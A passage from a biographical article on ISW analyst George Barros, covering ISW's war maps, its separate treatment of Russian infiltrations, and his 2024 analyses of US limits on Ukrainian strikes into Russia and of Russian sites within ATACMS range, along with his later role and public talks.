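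Mappers disagree about what such a video proves. Roman Pohorilyi, a founder of the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState, said his team first tries to find out whether the soldiers are still alive, have dug in and can get reinforcements. DeepState can ask its contacts in Ukrainian units, which ISW's rules do not allow. The Finland-based Black Bird Group assigns an area to whichever side generally has more control of it. The delwinstrategy commentary accepts a flag as evidence of control in a village if there is no credible sign that the enemy still operates there, but warns that people can stage, alter or misdate the footage. AI has increased that risk. In 2026, ISW published maps of eleven settlements that Russian sources had claimed using AI-altered videos.

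On the night of 15 to 16 November 2025, someone made an unauthorised edit to the interactive map. ISW (2025) apologised and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. ISW now displays a note while its staff are changing the map, and replaces it with another when the day's version is final.

ISW eventually put infiltrations on a separate map layer from advances and control. Barros explained the change in a video ISW (2026) released on 11 August 2026. The institute argued that Russia was using infiltration to make its progress look much faster than it was.

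The totals depend heavily on which category is counted. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry promoted a claim that its troops had taken 2,226 square kilometres in the first half of the year. ISW counted about 627 square kilometres that Russian troops had seized or infiltrated so far in 2026, and a net gain of only 81 in ground they held, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026). Infiltration may not account for the whole gap between ISW's figures, because the smaller one is a net total that also reflects land Ukraine recaptured in its spring and summer counteroffensive.

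## Leading the Russia team, later posts and media work

Barros took over ISW's Russia team between September 2023 and about the spring of 2024, and he kept the geospatial team as well. Clark still led the Russia team when Foreign Policy profiled it in September 2023. *Frontline Dispatch*, an episode of the podcast The Eastern Front, names Barros as the leader of both teams. The episode's undated summary describes Ukraine waiting for American aid while Russia claimed several settlements in the east. That fits the first months of 2024, before Congress approved a large, long-delayed aid package in April, but it could also fit the weeks just after the vote, before most of the weapons arrived.

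The Russia team writes the daily campaign assessments and the geospatial team draws the accompanying maps, so Barros now ran both parts of ISW's best-known work. ISW wrote in his December 2025 biography that he "oversees the Russia and Ukraine portfolio". His own subjects had changed little since he was a researcher: Russian information operations, the Kremlin's campaigns in Ukraine and Belarus, and Ukrainian politics.

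He also continued to be listed as an author of the daily reports. The assessment of 14 July 2025 (Evans, Harward and colleagues, 2025) opened with Donald Trump's announcement of military aid for Ukraine through NATO and his threat of tariffs on Russia's trading partners. Barros is the sixth of its seven authors, just before Frederick Kagan. His position is weak evidence of whether he drafted the text or reviewed it, because he was also at the end of the list in 2019, when he was a junior researcher.

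### *Putin's Safe Space*, May 2024

Barros is the sole author of two papers from 2024, so they are better evidence of his own work than the daily reports. *Putin's Safe Space* (Barros, 2024), published on 13 May, covers the Russian attack across the border into Ukraine's Kharkiv region that began on 10 May. At the time, the United States did not let Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia. Barros used measurements of what this rule protected to argue that the United States should relax it.

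Barros began with glide bombs, winged bombs that can travel far after an aircraft releases them. He gave their range as 40 to 60 kilometres and put the city of Kharkiv 40 kilometres from the border, so Russian pilots could bomb it from Russian airspace. He found that they could also reach 2,480 settlements in the Chernihiv, Sumy and Kharkiv regions this way, 869 of them in Kharkiv region, and about 42,400 square kilometres of land under Ukrainian control.

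Barros wrote "no fewer than" before the settlement counts, but they are closer to maximums than minimums because his endnotes show that he assumed the bombs glide 60 kilometres, the longest distance he had given. A bomb that glides only 40 kilometres would reach far fewer settlements, and an aircraft would have to release it right at the border to reach Kharkiv at all.

He also estimated that the rule shielded at least 1,750 square kilometres of land that the Russian military and security services used, an area about the size of Houston. He cites "Open Street Data" in an endnote, presumably meaning OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. It is practical for a quick estimate, though volunteers can miss a base or draw its boundary wrongly. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of that land mattered to the war.

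American officials had said that Ukraine could use US weapons only within its own territory and airspace. Barros thought this "very likely" also stopped Ukraine from shooting down aircraft over Russia, but acknowledged that the position on air defence around Kharkiv was less clear. Later in the paper he treated the ban on such interceptions as settled.

Kyiv Post reprinted the paper under Barros's name. The map of Russian bases that Michael McCaul showed Antony Blinken at a House hearing had the same subject and may have come from this work. On 31 May Blinken said President Biden had approved using American weapons against Russian forces massing across the border to attack. ISW noted that long-range strikes with ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, were still banned. The approval came less than three weeks after the paper, but the timing is not evidence that Barros influenced it.

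### The map of Russian bases, August 2024

On 23 August 2024, Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Russia had moved 90 percent of the aircraft it used for glide-bomb attacks out of range of ATACMS and the British-made Storm Shadow. Barros (2024) returned to the subject four days later in *Interactive Map*, replying that aircraft were only a small part of what the missiles could reach. He listed the coordinates of 245 Russian military and paramilitary "objects" within range, of which only 16 (6.5 percent) were air bases.

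The list includes ammunition depots, radar units, army headquarters, fuel stores and regional FSB offices. Two users of the social network X had compiled the underlying data, and Barros credited them by their usernames. ISW checked their findings, then worked out which sites ATACMS could reach.

That calculation depended on the geospatial team's daily work, because the targets a missile can reach depend on where it can be launched. ISW started from its map of who controlled the ground on 26 August. The same calculation using control of terrain in May had given 250 objects, including 17 air bases. Ukraine could reach 20 of the 245 with shorter-range rockets fired from its HIMARS launchers, which the United States already allowed it to use against Russia in limited circumstances. Only ATACMS could reach the other 225.

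*Hundreds of Russian Military Objects Are in Range of ATACMS* (Barros, 2024) showed these sites on an interactive map where readers could click on each one. The credit reads "Map by George Barros", whereas a team makes ISW's daily maps.

The total of 245 counts military units as well as places. Eight entries, including a division headquarters, two tank regiments and a medical battalion, lie within a kilometre of one another in the Rostov region. The list also has separate entries for 13 flying units and the air bases beside them, such as the fighter regiment at Millerovo and the air base there. Adding those units to the 16 bases would raise aviation's share of the list from 6.5 to about 12 percent. Barros's main point still holds, because most of the sites have nothing to do with aircraft.

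A site within range is also not necessarily a useful or lawful target. At least three entries are medical units, which the laws of war generally protect. Barros warned that many of the headquarters mattered mainly for training and storage because their combat units were away fighting in Ukraine. He still called the list conservative because it left out the field camps and new installations Russia had built near the border for the war. He thought it unlikely that Russia had emptied most of the sites as it had the airfields, since that would have disrupted its supplies and ISW had seen no sign of that.

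The list got press attention within two days. *Hundreds of Russian military targets within range of Ukrainian ATACMS, ISW finds* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reported the figures on 28 August. The next day, *Hundreds of Russian military facilities still within range of Ukraine's US-supplied ATACMS* (Ivashkiv, 2024) reproduced the map for the Ukrainian news site Ukrainska Pravda. Barros also presented the findings in a video, *Hundreds of Known Russian Military Targets are in Range of ATACMS* (Institute for the Study of War, 2024). The Euromaidan Press headline and the video's title use "targets", a stronger term than "objects", which Barros had used in the title of his report.

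### Director of Innovation and Open Source Tradecraft

Barros changed jobs between 18 December 2025, when his ISW biography still gave both team-lead titles, and 25 May 2026, when the television network NTD used his new title in *Character of War Shifting in Favor of Ukraine, Think Tank Says* (2026). The earlier date is less certain because organisations can be slow to update biographies, but the ISW staff page *Daniel Mealie* supports it, since on 17 December it still listed Barros's eventual successor as a deputy team lead.

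By September 2026, Kateryna Stepanenko led the Russia team and Mealie led the geospatial team, according to Institute for the Study of War's *Who we are*. Mealie had joined ISW as a geospatial intern in 2022 and became a full-time employee the following year. Stepanenko had worked on the daily assessments since February 2022 and had also helped make the maps, according to Institute for the Study of War's *Kateryna Stepanenko*. The geospatial team had grown from four people in August 2023 to ten.

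The staff page does not describe Barros's new job. "Tradecraft" means the working methods of intelligence analysts, so the title suggests that he develops research methods instead of managing the daily reports. His August 2026 video about showing infiltrations separately on the map fits that reading. ISW still lists him first on the Russia and Ukraine team, which also has an "innovation associate" who may work with him.

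His two known predecessors as head of the Russia team also became directors. Bugayova directs ISW's Cognitive Warfare Project, and Clark directs its Defense of Europe Project. Barros's move therefore looks like a usual next step for a former team lead, though nothing public shows whether it brought him more staff or authority.

### The report of May 2026

Barros continued to work on the war in his new post. NTD names him as a co-author of *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, a long report that the Institute for the Study of War published on 25 May 2026. It examined whether Ukraine was beginning to escape "positional" warfare, in which neither army can break through and the front moves slowly. He and his co-authors thought a new phase of the war might be starting, but that it was too early to tell whether Ukraine's forces would restore movement to the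 battlefield. They expected Ukraine's new methods to work only until Russia countered them.

As part of their evidence, they calculated from the maps that Russian forces had advanced by an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure left out infiltrated areas. Including them gave about 4.6 square kilometres a day up to 21 May, still less than half the 2025 rate.

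They also used ISW's collection of images to count Ukrainian strikes on Russian air defences. They found at least 107 since November 2025, 89 of which ISW had geolocated. For Russian casualties and recruitment, they had to rely mainly on Ukrainian and Western officials. Those figures are harder to check, and Ukraine's government had an interest in showing high Russian losses.

Barros discussed the findings in the press that week. The Hill's *Ukraine* (2026) quoted him as saying that, for the first time since 2023, Ukraine had managed to "take back more terrain than the Russians did". According to the report, Ukraine gained more ground than Russia in the last two weeks of February and again in April, when Russia lost a net 116 square kilometres. Over the first five months of the year, however, Russia gained more ground than Ukraine.

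### Interviews, talks and briefings

Barros's biographies describe a larger press record than the dated examples can show. A biography that Georgetown University used in early 2023 says his "work and interviews" had featured in outlets including the Washington Post, the BBC, the Associated Press, Reuters and Voice of America. It gives no dates, and "work" could include maps or quotations from reports. The biography separately lists organisations that had republished the maps, and the BBC, Reuters and the Washington Post appear on both lists. The New York Times, The Guardian and the Financial Times appear only on the list for maps, which is not evidence that they interviewed him.

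The Hill's article and the Foreign Policy profile are clearer examples of reporters quoting him. NTD quoted his post on X, so its article is press coverage but not an interview. His episode of The Eastern Front was a longer conversation about where Russia might attack next, which weapons could help Ukraine and what China stood to gain from Russian advances.

His early public talks focused on ISW's maps. Georgetown University advertised a lunchtime event called *Mapping the Ukraine War with George Barros*, moderated by Professor Paul Miller, for Tuesday 7 February, a date that fits 2023. On 16 March 2023 he spoke by Zoom to the New York Map Society. He was to explain how ISW collects data, judges its sources and expresses uncertainty, and what it leaves off its maps.

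He later spoke to the Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), a Dublin think tank, about how open-source research was changing intelligence work and about the state of the war. The event page, *Open-Source Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, is undated but lists him as the lead of both teams, which suggests late 2023 or afterward. IIEA's podcast of the talk was online by 28 November 2024.

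In early 2025 he returned to his old university for a public discussion of the war's first three years, *Ukraine: 3 Years Standing Up to Russian Aggression*. William & Mary lists him with the journalist and policy expert Elina Beketova, and Professor Stephen Hanson led the discussion. It was broader than his mapping talks, covering Ukraine's battlefield strategy, politics and efforts to keep international support.

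The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) said in 2024 that Barros also "regularly briefs senior military and political decision-makers". This is plausible for someone who led both teams, but ISW doesn't name the officials or say what they did with the information.
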